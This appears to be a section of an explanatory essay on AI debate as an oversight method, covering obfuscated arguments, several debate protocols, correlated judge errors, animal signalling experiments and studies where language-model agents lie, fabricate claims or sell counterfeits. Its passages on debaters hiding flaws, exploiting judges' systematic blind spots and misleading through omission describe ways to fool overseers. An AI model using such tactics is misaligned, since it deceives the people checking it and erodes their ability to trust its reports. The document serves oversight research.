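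Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime because nothing between 2 and its square root divides it. The number is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. She splits the range into ten parts and says that none of them contains a divisor. Nine of these ten statements are true. Bob picks a part, Alice splits it into ten again, and after about 300 rounds the judge checks a single division. To pick the right part every time, Bob would have to know the divisor, and no known method can find it in a reasonable time. If he picks at random, his chance of reaching it is about 1 in $10^{300}$. Yet both debaters know that Alice is wrong, because the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its divisors.

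If the number really were prime, the debate would look the same. Alice would say that none of the ten parts contained a divisor, Bob would pick one, and the judge's division would leave a remainder. The judge therefore can't tell whether Alice's claim is true. Bob could say that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument, so this doesn't help the judge decide.

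In this example the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test and ignore the debate. The problem is more serious when the judge can't check the debaters' reasons for doubt, such as an intuition from long experience that a patch is bad. A critic as capable as the advocate may then know that the advocate is lying and still expose almost nothing. Unless the critic exposes a false argument, the debater who made it is penalized no more than for a true one. According to the 2025 paper, obfuscation emerged naturally in Barnes's practical work, so training may well lead to it in some settings.

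### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2024, prevents Alice from hiding the flaw. She has to write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob names one step, and the judge checks only that step.

Bob can now find any error by working through the argument from start to finish. If solving the problem takes $T$ steps, an honest debater needs about $T\log T$ steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts legal contracts, where people could judge a few sentences per contract and still provide a reliable training signal for the whole document.

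Alice's trick with the prime number fails under these rules, because she would have to write out around $10^{300}$ divisions. An honest Alice with a real prime could still win by writing a shorter proof. But the rules also exclude any true claim whose full justification is too long to write. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares these rules to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer every possible criticism in advance.

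The 2024 paper also allows for judges who disagree with one another. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice has to exclude studies with clear flaws. She claims that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

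This works only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in such percentages. Let $K$ be the largest possible change in the conclusion's probability, divided by the largest change in any single percentage. The number of human judgements needed is then of order $K^2$. An average of many people's answers has a small $K$. But $K$ is large if the question is whether an odd number of people said yes, because one person can reverse the answer, as one switch could with the light in the earlier example. Even with $K = 1$, the published bound has the judge draw about 20 million samples to settle one challenge, though a tighter analysis could presumably reduce this a lot.

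### Making the critic estimate instead of search

Prover-estimator debate returns to shorter debates, in which nobody writes out the full argument, and doesn't require Bob, the estimator, to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the parts of that subclaim until a person can judge what is left. Alice gains when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more if the error is large.

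In the prime-number example, Bob can reply that exactly one of the ten parts contains a divisor and that each part is equally likely to contain it. This fits his belief that the number isn't prime, and it gives each part a 90 per cent chance of containing no divisor. To benefit, Alice has to find a part for which 90 per cent is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the divisor is either. She will probably choose a part without one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, and after another round like this he will be off by about 1 point. Bob therefore wins if neither debater can find the flaw.

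But Bob can use the same reply against an honest Alice. Suppose a patch is secure only if it blocks all of 100 attacks, and it does. Bob says that exactly one attack gets through and that he can't tell which. He puts the chance that the patch blocks any particular attack at 99 per cent, which is nearly right. Yet his estimates imply that the patch is certainly insecure. Alice knows the patch is secure, but she can only point to an error of one percentage point in each estimate.

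The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of each subclaim can make the conclusion wrong with a probability of at most

$$\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

In the patch example, errors of 0.01 make the conclusion wrong for certain, so $\rho$ is 100. A conclusion that needs only a majority of many pieces of evidence, and has a comfortable majority, has a much smaller $\rho$. (An early preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. The current definition corrects this.)

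If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. The rules can reject false claims without stability, so instability makes debate less useful without making it less safe. Mathematical proofs tend to be unstable because one bad step can ruin them. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and use debate for claims that rest on messier evidence.

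The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't, on average, tell them from the truth. If nearly all questions have stable arguments that Alice can find, and Bob has enough computing power, then at equilibrium Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones she gets wrong.

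The amount of computation Bob needs may be a practical obstacle. It is modest relative to Alice's when she uses few subclaims, but the proof's bound on it grows in proportion to $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and roughly $10^{89}$ for 99.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

In October 2026 Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen proposed simpler rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too fragile, meaning that a few errors would reverse its conclusion. If he is right, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and they debate it in the same way. This repeats until the human judge decides the last subclaim.

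Suppose everyone agrees to believe a claim if a majority of the relevant papers are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. One random check among the 66 has a chance of at least 17/66 of finding a misreported paper. With any large number of papers, a claim of two thirds gives

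$$\frac{2/3 - 1/2}{2/3} = \frac14.$$

Ten independent checks would expose the lie about 94 per cent of the time. Bob doesn't need to know which papers Alice has misreported.

If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper may make her statement false, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. He therefore objects that the argument is too fragile. The following table compares several arguments based on 99 papers.

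| Papers the claim needs | Papers Alice reports in favour | Fewest misreports if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a misreport | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 1% | 99 |

Here $\rho$ is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument, a quantity from complexity theory that equals the $\rho$ in the stability condition. If each subclaim has a weight $t_i$, then $\rho$ is the smallest possible sum of the weights such that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has total weight at least 1. With 66 papers reported in favour, each of them gets a weight of 1/17, because 17 errors are enough to reverse the conclusion, and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false,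 her errors have total weight at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

The debate may continue through several levels, since whether a paper is correct may itself depend on further subclaims. At each level Bob has a chance of at least $1/\rho$ of staying on the trail of an error. With $d$ levels, he exposes a false claim with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}.$$

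With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, a single run has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 293 repetitions expose it with 99 per cent probability. If Alice gave 99 subclaims for each claim at every level, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final statements.

Both $\rho$ and $d$ have to be small. If Alice argues that a number is prime by splitting the range into ten parts, all ten statements have to be true, so $\rho = 10$ and a limit of 4 would exclude her argument. Splitting the range into two parts each time would lower $\rho$ to 2, but she would then need about 1,000 levels, and Bob's chance of exposing her would be about 1 in $2^{1000}$.

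### Why honesty becomes a dominant strategy

Suppose the claim is true and Alice has a sturdy enough argument for it. If she reports every subclaim correctly, she wins whatever Bob does, because he can't show that the argument is too fragile and she can defend any subclaim he picks.

If the claim is false, Bob can follow a fixed procedure: he calculates the weights, objects if the argument is too fragile, and otherwise picks at random. With enough repetitions, this almost certainly exposes Alice, whatever her strategy. The guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average across questions.

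A true claim can lose if its only arguments are fragile. For example, if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, an honest Alice loses unless she can find another argument for it. The defence offered for this result is that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on dozens of fuzzy judgements all being exactly right.

They also prove that no other rules can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box. Suppose a checker sees all of Alice's subclaims at every level, has an honest Bob's help, and can put $m$ questions to a human judge. If every step has sensitivity at least $\rho$ and the final questions are all different, some set of changes to the judge's answers would reverse the conclusion, and the chance that the checker asks about any of them is at most $m/\rho^d$. A checker who wants to be right 90 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false,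 therefore needs at least $0.8\rho^d$ human judgements. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$ levels, that is 52.

Better rules would have to use some knowledge of how human judgement works. The proof of IP = PSPACE can use such knowledge about ordinary computer programs because their code is available. The authors think it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgement this way, but leave open whether some weaker kind of knowledge would help. They also cite 2026 work by Chen, Kalai and Xi, who don't need a second debater when an argument still holds if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong.

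### What the proofs assume of the judge

All these debates end when a person answers a simple question, and the proofs use human judgement to define which answer is correct. They therefore show that debate can reach the conclusion people would reach if they could examine the whole argument carefully. If people would still be wrong, debate will reproduce their mistake.

Even the last question may be hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind assume that one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. It gives an example where experts may well disagree, which is how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming. Splitting up a problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how far this holds for AI safety research. *Human-LLM Deliberation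 as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for fallible judges by including in its guarantees both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

When debates are repeated, a judge's rare, random mistakes can make an honest debater lose most of the time. In the example with 293 repetitions, Alice loses if the judge rejects her final statement in any one of them. If the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true statements, an honest Alice loses about 95 per cent of the time. If a jury of five such judges decided each statement by majority vote, and their errors were independent, she would lose only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

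Juries help much less when their members make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of the vote's error as proportional to

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{J}\,\bigl[1+(J-1)c\bigr],$$

where $J$ is the number of judges, $e$ is each judge's error rate and $c$ is the correlation between their errors. If $c = 0$, five judges reduce the variance to a fifth. If $c = 0.7$, they reduce it only to 76 per cent, which makes them worth about 1.3 independent judges, and no number of additional judges would bring it below 70 per cent.

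Correlations of this size occur in practice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models and above 0.94 for juries of Qwen3 models. Combining different families of models wasn't enough to make the errors independent. For the smallest Qwen3 model, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of seven AI judges were also not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

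The way a jury combines its members' opinions also matters. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves that one corrupted judge can distort an ordinary poll without limit. If four judges give a case scores of 6, 6, 7 and 7 and a fifth gives it 1,000, the average is about 205, while the median is 7. The paper proposes a rule that tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury, but the rule doesn't protect against an error that most of the judges share.

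### When debaters look for the judge's errors

Systematic errors are especially dangerous in debate because Alice chooses the subclaims, and so influences what the judge is asked. Suppose she misreports 17 of the 66 papers, and all 17 have a kind of flaw that the judge never notices. Bob still picks one of them about a quarter of the time, but the judge approves it, so her risk of exposure falls to zero even if the judge is right about all the other papers.

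Debaters who train against a judge may learn where its errors are and build arguments that exploit them. This is judge exploitation, and it makes the judge's average accuracy a poor guide to the risk. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues give reasons to expect that people will find AI systems hard to supervise. The systems act quickly, opaquely and on a large scale, and they can solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways.

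*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats the problem as one of designing a whole procedure that remains safe even though the people it consults make both random and systematic mistakes. Asking enough people can average out the random mistakes. Systematic mistakes require arguments that still reach the right conclusion when some answers are wrong. For example, a claim might need support from at least 50 of 99 papers and have support from 66. If the judges wrongly reject any 16 of those 66, a count of their verdicts still gives the right result, but it fails if a shared prejudice leads them to reject 17.

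This kind of guarantee requires assuming some limit on how often people are systematically wrong. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Wei Dai objected that experiments can't establish such a limit for many of the questions that matter, because nobody has an independent way to know the right answers. The objection is serious because a developer could measure people's errors only on questions with known answers, and would then have to assume that people are about as reliable on the others.

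### What else a safety case needs

Even with a good judge, these proofs show only that honest strategies win. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues write that a developer also needs good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that the model explores enough strategies during training. Combined with debate, these would make the reward favour the right behaviour (outer alignment). To make the model behave that way (inner alignment), they rely on online training, which continues while the model is in use. They expect this to work well enough only in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster.

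The restriction to low stakes fits the guarantees, because prover-estimator debate allows errors on a small fraction of questions. A developer can accept such errors from a model that suggests many minor code changes, but not if one bad change could be catastrophic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the safety case also depends on a trustworthy reward signal. It tests whether debate makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate, which is a narrower requirement.

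Training also has to come near equilibrium, and the protocols may make this slow. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, an Alice who lies may win 63 of every 64 single debates, while an honest Alice wins them all. If training scores each debate separately, honesty's advantage may therefore be only 1.6 percentage points. With that advantage, under the replicator equation, an honest strategy that starts at 1 per cent would take about 294 units of time to become as common as the dishonest one, compared with 46 for the 10-point advantage in the earlier example.

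A slight bias in the judge could also erase such a small advantage. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 2 per cent of an honest Alice's final statements, but none of a dishonest Alice's true ones, because the dishonest Alice has picked subclaims that sound plausible. Honesty then wins 98 per cent of debates and lying wins up to 98.4 per cent, so training would favour lying, although honesty would be the dominant strategy before a perfect judge. Scoring many debates together would make lies easier to catch, but it would also require many more human judgements, giving the judge more chances to reject an honest case.

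## Tests of signalling theory in animals and in laboratory games with people

The models and proofs so far assume that players find their best strategies. Experiments with animals and people test how often they do, and what happens to senders of false signals.

### What exaggerated begging costs a nestling

For about forty years biologists have looked for a harm from begging that keeps chicks honest about their hunger. In Charles Godfray's influential model, hungry chicks beg harder because they gain more from extra food, and well-fed chicks don't copy them because begging diverts resources from growth and health. Some experiments found that chicks forced to beg more grew more slowly, but others found no difference. Studies of five species found that begging more weakened the chicks' immune response, but in many of these studies the researchers also stimulated the high-begging chicks more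 often, which may have caused stress that weakened the response by itself.

Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, removed this difference. They took 58 spotless starling nestlings, two from each of 29 nests in central Spain, and kept them in an incubator for a two-day experiment. In 12 feeding sessions a day, both chicks from a nest heard the same recording of a parent's feeding call and received the same amount of food. One chick was fed as soon as it opened its beak, while the other had to keep begging for another 30 seconds. The chicks that had to wait begged for 34 seconds at a time on average, 3.7 times as long as their nestmates. Per hour, they begged about 1.7 times as long as wild chicks of the same age.

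Parejo-Pulido and colleagues measured body mass, a stress hormone, seven markers of immune function and five of oxidative stress, which is chemical damage from reactive forms of oxygen. None of the 14 measures differed significantly between the two groups. They conclude that the effects were too small to matter biologically, which is somewhat stronger than their data allow. The 95 per cent confidence interval for body mass runs from a loss of about 2 grams to a gain of about 2 grams, in birds that weighed roughly 50 grams. Two days may also be too short to reveal a slow effect.

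The result counts against the idea that damage to a chick's own health deters exaggeration. It doesn't refute the broader theory that honesty depends on what a signaller loses by deviating, since that loss may rise sharply only where begging becomes deceptive. The forced chicks begged more than they needed to, but their hourly total stayed within the range seen in the wild. Researchers can't easily push chicks further, because a full chick won't beg voluntarily. The loss may also come from outside the chick's body, since loud begging can attract predators or take food from siblings, and parents may ignore a chick that overdoes it.

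The experiment also held food constant, so the chicks gained nothing by begging longer. To find out whether chicks benefit overall from exaggerating their hunger, researchers would have to measure the gains as well as the harm. It would count against the theory if well-fed chicks could get more food by begging like hungry ones, without harming themselves or their relatives, but still begged honestly.

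Developers can run the equivalent test more easily on AI debaters, by assigning some of them a false answer to defend and measuring how much less often those debaters win.

### Rivals that punish bluffs

Some paper wasps have facial spots that indicate how well they fight. In the species *Polistes dominulus*, queens with more broken-up spots tend to be larger and to rank higher in the colony. Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* describes how Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale altered these patterns in 2004 with model-aeroplane paint. The paint made fights worse when it changed the pattern, but not when it left the pattern unchanged.

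The rivals might have been reacting to an unusual face, or to a face that didn't match the wasp's behaviour. Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, distinguished between these possibilities by changing behaviour as well. They painted some wasps to look like stronger fighters and gave some a hormone that made them more aggressive. According to Scientific American's *Paper Wasps Punish Phonies*, each of these wasps then spent two hours with an unaltered wasp it had never met.

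Weak wasps that were made to look strong but still acted weak received more aggression than any other group. Weak wasps that were made to act strong but still looked weak received little aggression, but their rivals refused to submit to them. Rivals rarely picked on weak wasps that were made to both look and act strong.

The third group is the most worrying for AI debate. Rivals punished wasps whose behaviour didn't match their faces, but largely spared those that bluffed consistently in both. (The hormone may have made these wasps harder to beat, in which case their painted faces had become accurate.) A judge who checks whether the parts of an argument fit together could similarly accept a false but consistent argument.

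Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal in cooperative fish*, found a similar response to a signal that can change within a single encounter. The Princess of Burundi cichlid has a dark stripe on its face that turns pale when the fish loses a fight. The change takes little effort because the fish only has to move pigment within its skin cells. The researchers darkened or paled the stripes of some fish and showed each fish its own reflection, which it treats as a rival. The fish retaliated against reflections that showed a false signal, whereas a darker stripe should have reduced attacks if it worked only by frightening rivals. The mirror ensured that both rivals had exactly the same size and strength. But a reflection also returns every threat immediately, so the fights may have escalated more than they would between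 two real fish.

In both species the signal is easy to fake, but rivals who can test it deter faking. This supports the claim that a signal can stay honest without being hard to produce if rivals check it. Debaters may have a stronger reason to check than wasps do, because a debater who exposes a false argument wins, while a wasp that challenges a strong-looking stranger risks a hard fight. But fighting reliably reveals a wasp's weakness, and a debater who suspects an obfuscated argument may have no comparable test.

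The evidence is weaker for the house sparrow's black bib, which Lachmann and colleagues used as an example of a signal that rivals can test. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (2018) combined the available studies and found only a small association between bib size and dominance, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The average effect was medium-sized in published studies but essentially zero in unpublished ones, and the published effects had shrunk over time. If the bib doesn't indicate fighting ability, it isn't an example of a signal kept honest by punishment.

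The sparrow research also illustrates selective disclosure. Each published study may have reported its own data accurately, but a reader who saw only those studies would have reached the wrong conclusion. The same bias could affect the wasp and cichlid results, which also need repeated tests.

### Inherited signals and composed arguments

Animal signals are an imperfect guide to debate because animals inherit signals that developed over many generations, while debaters compose new arguments for each case. A wasp can't grow a different face after losing a fight, but a debater whose false argument fails can try another in the next debate. Punishment therefore deters false arguments only if opponents can also expose ones they have never seen before.

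Training does pass on general ways of arguing, such as citing tests that nobody ran. If opponents regularly expose such a habit, it should become rarer, much as an unsuccessful bluff does in an animal population. An argument also contains far more information than a facial pattern, which gives a debater more ways to mislead but also gives the opponent more to check.

Animals that learn a signal during an experiment are a closer comparison. In *Why not lie?*, Polnaszek and Stephens had pairs of blue jays play a signalling game and varied the cost of signalling. When the birds' interests conflicted, the signallers often deceived their partners if the cost was low, but did so much less if it was high. When the birds had the same interests, they signalled honestly even without a cost. The jays learned from the rewards they received, so the result shows that costs can maintain honesty without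 generations of natural selection.

Repeated encounters can also help keep signals honest. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* uses a mathematical model to show that honest signals that take little effort to make can evolve between individuals with conflicting interests if they keep meeting. Its example is female rhesus macaques, which use honest calls in such situations. But a debater in training usually has no reputation to protect.

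### Do people learn the predicted equilibria?

The hybrid equilibrium is a delicate balance in which some false senders copy true ones and receivers believe some of the signals. Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020), in *Communication without common interest*, tested whether people would reach it. People played a signalling game in which sending a signal cost too little to align the sender's interests with the receiver's. The participants learned to communicate with partly informative signals, as the theory predicts. *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, contrasts this result with the philosopher Paul Grice's view of conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers try to make themselves understood.

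The comparison group in this experiment played a game in which the two sides had the same interests. The experiment therefore shows that partial honesty can persist when interests conflict, but not which feature of the costs sustains it. For AI debate, it suggests that arguments could still carry some information when the penalty for lying is too low to stop every lie. But as the earlier calculations showed, that information may not make a judge's verdicts more accurate.

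In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) varied the costs directly in a game with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, half of the players were senders, and the computer made half of the senders high-quality and half low-quality. Each sender chose one of two abstract symbols, and a receiver then decided whether to give that sender a prize. A sender who got the prize earned 1,200 forints, roughly €4. The receiver earned the same amount for rewarding a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. The players then learned the sender's type and changed partners and roles. Each game lasted 20 rounds.

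The experiment compared three arrangements of costs. In one, both symbols cost a given sender the same. In another, one symbol, the strong signal, cost every sender 1,500 forints more than the weak one, which is more than the prize was worth. In the third, the strong signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 more but high-quality senders only 200 more. This last arrangement satisfies the separating condition:

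$$k_T = 200 < 1{,}200 < k_F = 1{,}500.$$

Within each arrangement, the researchers also varied the total amount high-quality senders paid for the strong signal. Some paid 100 forints, some paid nothing, and some received 100. The handicap principle predicts honesty only when they pay. Instead, the extra cost of the strong signal determined whether senders were honest, as expected if the cost of deviation is what matters.

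| Extra cost of the strong signal | Signals that matched the sender's type | Right decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 for all senders | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low-quality senders, 200 for high-quality senders | 71% | 58% |

The total cost of the strong signal to high-quality senders made little difference to honesty. Signals matched the sender's type 60 per cent of the time when high-quality senders paid for the strong signal, 57 per cent when it was free to them and 59 per cent when they received money for it. Honesty was highest when the strong signal cost low-quality senders more and high-quality senders received money for sending it.

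Receivers did better than chance only in the third arrangement. A high cost for everyone therefore did not make the signals useful, which supports the earlier objection to requiring a fifty-page case from every debater. Because the symbols were abstract, players couldn't rely on the signals' appearance or content, which makes this a fairly clean test of costs.

Even in the third arrangement, signalling was far from fully honest. By the last rounds, more than 90 per cent of low-quality senders were using the weak signal, but only about 65 per cent of high-quality senders had switched to the strong one. The costs had deterred most low-quality senders from mimicking high-quality ones, but many high-quality senders had not yet learned that the strong signal would earn them more.

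Receivers failed to use much of the information in the signals. If they had rewarded every strong signal and refused every weak one, they would have been right 71 per cent of the time instead of 58 per cent. They rewarded about 80 per cent of strong signals, but also 36 per cent of weak ones, even though most weak signals came from low-quality senders. Raising the cost of deception may therefore improve verdicts less than it improves signals, unless the judge also learns how to respond. These receivers found out after every round whether they had been right, an advantage that a judge in a debate often lacks.

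In the middle arrangement, high-quality senders surprisingly chose the strong signal more often than low-quality senders did, although it lost money for both. Számadó and colleagues suggest two explanations. Players switched roles every round, so each stood to gain from a system of honest signals. People may also generally tend to tell the truth.

### When messages are verifiable

In these games, a low-quality sender could choose the strong signal by paying its cost. Frechette (2017) reports on experiments that changed this by varying whether messages were verifiable. When messages were verifiable, senders were more informative and receivers more responsive. Both changes were in the direction disclosure theory predicts, but the amounts of information differed from the predictions.

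Unravelling also requires receivers to treat silence as bad news. Receivers in the Budapest experiment, which wasn't a disclosure game, could draw a similar inference when a sender failed to send the strong signal, but they did so only some of the time. A debate judge who is equally lenient about missing evidence would give debaters a reason to withhold it.

Frechette also varied whether senders could commit in advance to a rule for sending messages. Suppose 40 of 100 patches work and the manager accepts any patch with at least a 50% chance of working. An AI system could announce that it will recommend all 40 working patches and 40 of the 60 broken ones. If the system has to follow this rule, the manager will accept all 80. In the earlier example, where the system could not commit, the manager accepted only one in four of these recommendations.

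A more demanding manager gets more information. If the manager accepts only recommendations that are at least 80 per cent likely to be right, the system can recommend at most 10 broken patches along with the 40 working ones. In these experiments, senders also provided more information when receivers demanded more.

As theory predicts, commitment also made unverifiable messages more informative, because senders could make their words credible, but it made verifiable ones less informative. Without commitment, receivers can infer that a silent sender has something to hide. They cannot infer this if the sender has committed to staying silent in certain cases, whether the news is good or bad.

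A trained AI model with fixed parameters resembles a committed sender, provided the judge knows how often its arguments have been right. The judge could then demand a better record before accepting the model's claims. But this demand would change the model's behaviour only if developers retrained it to meet that standard, and they would need a reliable way to identify its past errors.

### People's reluctance to lie

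People often reveal more than self-interest seems to justify. In one cheap-talk experiment, the sender saw a number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and wanted the receiver to overestimate it. Their interests conflicted enough that, in theory, the messages should have carried no information. But when senders said 5, the true number averaged 3.25. In 44 per cent of these cases it was 1, compared with the 20 per cent expected if the messages were uninformative. The senders exaggerated, but a receiver who allowed for this could still learn from what they said.

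de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders use free messages, burn money to show that they were serious, or do both. The senders preferred free messages. As the interests of senders and receivers diverged further, those messages tended to lose credibility, and senders with high types began to burn money. Kartik's model, in which lying makes the sender worse off, fitted their behaviour best, so a dislike of lying could explain it.

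However, people in these games sometimes tell the truth for reasons other than a dislike of lying. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, had teams make decisions in games with and without a strategic element. They found that the vast majority of truthful behaviour in the strategic games was also the best response to what the senders believed about their opponents. A sender who expects to be disbelieved may mislead most effectively by telling the truth. The experiments therefore measure how much information people share more reliably than how much they mind lying.

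*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* points out that excessive truth-telling could also result from the limited language that cheap talk experiments allow. People who have to name a number must either lie or tell the truth, but if they can write freely, they can also mislead by being vague. AI debaters write freely, so they might mislead a judge even if they are strongly reluctant to state falsehoods.

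If people do dislike lying, they have a reason to be honest that a debater rewarded only for winning may lack. If enough senders refuse to lie, signals can stay honest on average, as in the earlier example where most senders with false claims wouldn't gain by faking a case. A language model may start with a similar reluctance, either from its training data or because developers trained it to be honest. But if lying wins more debates, training on the judge's verdicts will weaken that reluctance.

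## Language models as senders when lying and checking are varied

Researchers can test language models in the same signalling games as people, and can change the rules while keeping the players identical. The main experiments here used models that had not been trained to win the game.

### One sender under three levels of checking

In *Verification Required*, one model, the sender, describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another model, the judge. The sender is given scores from 0 to 4 on 12 or 24 attributes. The judge can check half of them, such as a car's service records, but not the other half, such as how gently the owner drove it. After reading the claims, the judge makes a few checks, each of which reduces its payoff, and then estimates every attribute. The sender gains from accurate estimates of some attributes and high estimates of others. Each claim slightly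 reduces the sender's payoff. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses everything it would have gained from persuasion.

The game was rerun under two other sets of rules, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the judge. Under free talk, the sender faces no penalty for any claim, and the judge can't check anything. Under disclosure, the judge sees the true value of every attribute the sender mentions.

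With free talk, the sender fabricated much more about the normally checkable attributes and exaggerated much more about the others. With disclosure, it largely stopped fabricating but mentioned only favourable attributes. The judge's estimates were most accurate under disclosure and least accurate under free talk. As checking got weaker, the judge also rejected more true claims and guessed lower values for attributes the sender had left out.

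Checking therefore led the sender to leave out information rather than make it up, which harmed this judge less. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the free-talk version removed the cost of making claims as well as the checks, so the sender may have made more false claims partly because it could make more claims overall. The instructions also called for plausible excuses for anything the sender left out. And GPT-5 mini was the judge most likely to reject true claims in the main tournament between five models.

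The tournament suggests why omission can work. In the games with 24 attributes, senders left out attributes carrying at least half of the total importance weight. Full unravelling would require judges to assume the worst about the missing attributes, but at least three of the five judges guessed values close to the average. Some leniency was reasonable, because making a claim lowered a sender's payoff, and a sender might stay silent just to avoid that.

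### What a liar stands to lose

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, changed the penalty for lying. Copies of GPT-4o bought and sold products whose quality only the seller knew. A seller earned 4 from an honest sale of a good product and 6 from passing off a bad product as good. In one market, only buyers' ratings discouraged cheating. In the other, sellers could also stake 8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer who found the claim false could pay 1 to challenge it and collect the stake. If buyers challenge with probability $p$, a staked lie earns

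$$6 - 8p,$$

which is less than honesty earns once $p$ is above one quarter.

Adding stakes reduced average counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0 over five runs of each market. Total sales rose, and the counterfeit share fell from about 13 to 3 per cent. Sellers could still lie without staking anything, so the scheme also relied on buyers caring about stakes. In the market with ratings alone, every seller planned to cheat just before the market closed, when a bad rating would no longer matter. The stakes were less effective when the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war. Counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with stakes and 9.8 without, a difference too small to mean much in five runs.

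A check also has to cover the right fact. In Erlei and Meub (2026), *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, GPT-5.1 played experts who diagnose a customer's problem and sell either a cheap treatment, which solves only small problems, or an expensive one, which solves both small and large problems. In one-off encounters without rules, experts with no stated objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Experts could no longer do this when customers could verify which treatment they had received, but fraud remained widespread because customers still couldn't tell which treatment they needed. Making experts liable for solving the problem stopped them from giving the cheap treatment for large problems. A judge who can confirm that a patch passed a test, but not that it was the right test, is in much the same position as the customers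 who could only verify their treatment.

### Advisers with a known bias

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight models play the Crawford–Sobel game, in which the sender wants the judge to overestimate a number by a fixed amount $d$, and the message affects payoffs only through the judge's estimate. The sender saw the number, which was between 0 and 1, along with $d$ and the payoff rule, and sent one short message. The researchers used 200 numbers for each condition and measured how much a judge could learn about the number from the messages, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

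| Bias $d$ | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The last column leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format too often. The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but always far more than they would in equilibrium. They usually reported the true number plus $d$. This matches the inflated language in Kartik's model, although lying carried no penalty here. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the models to maximise their own payoff.

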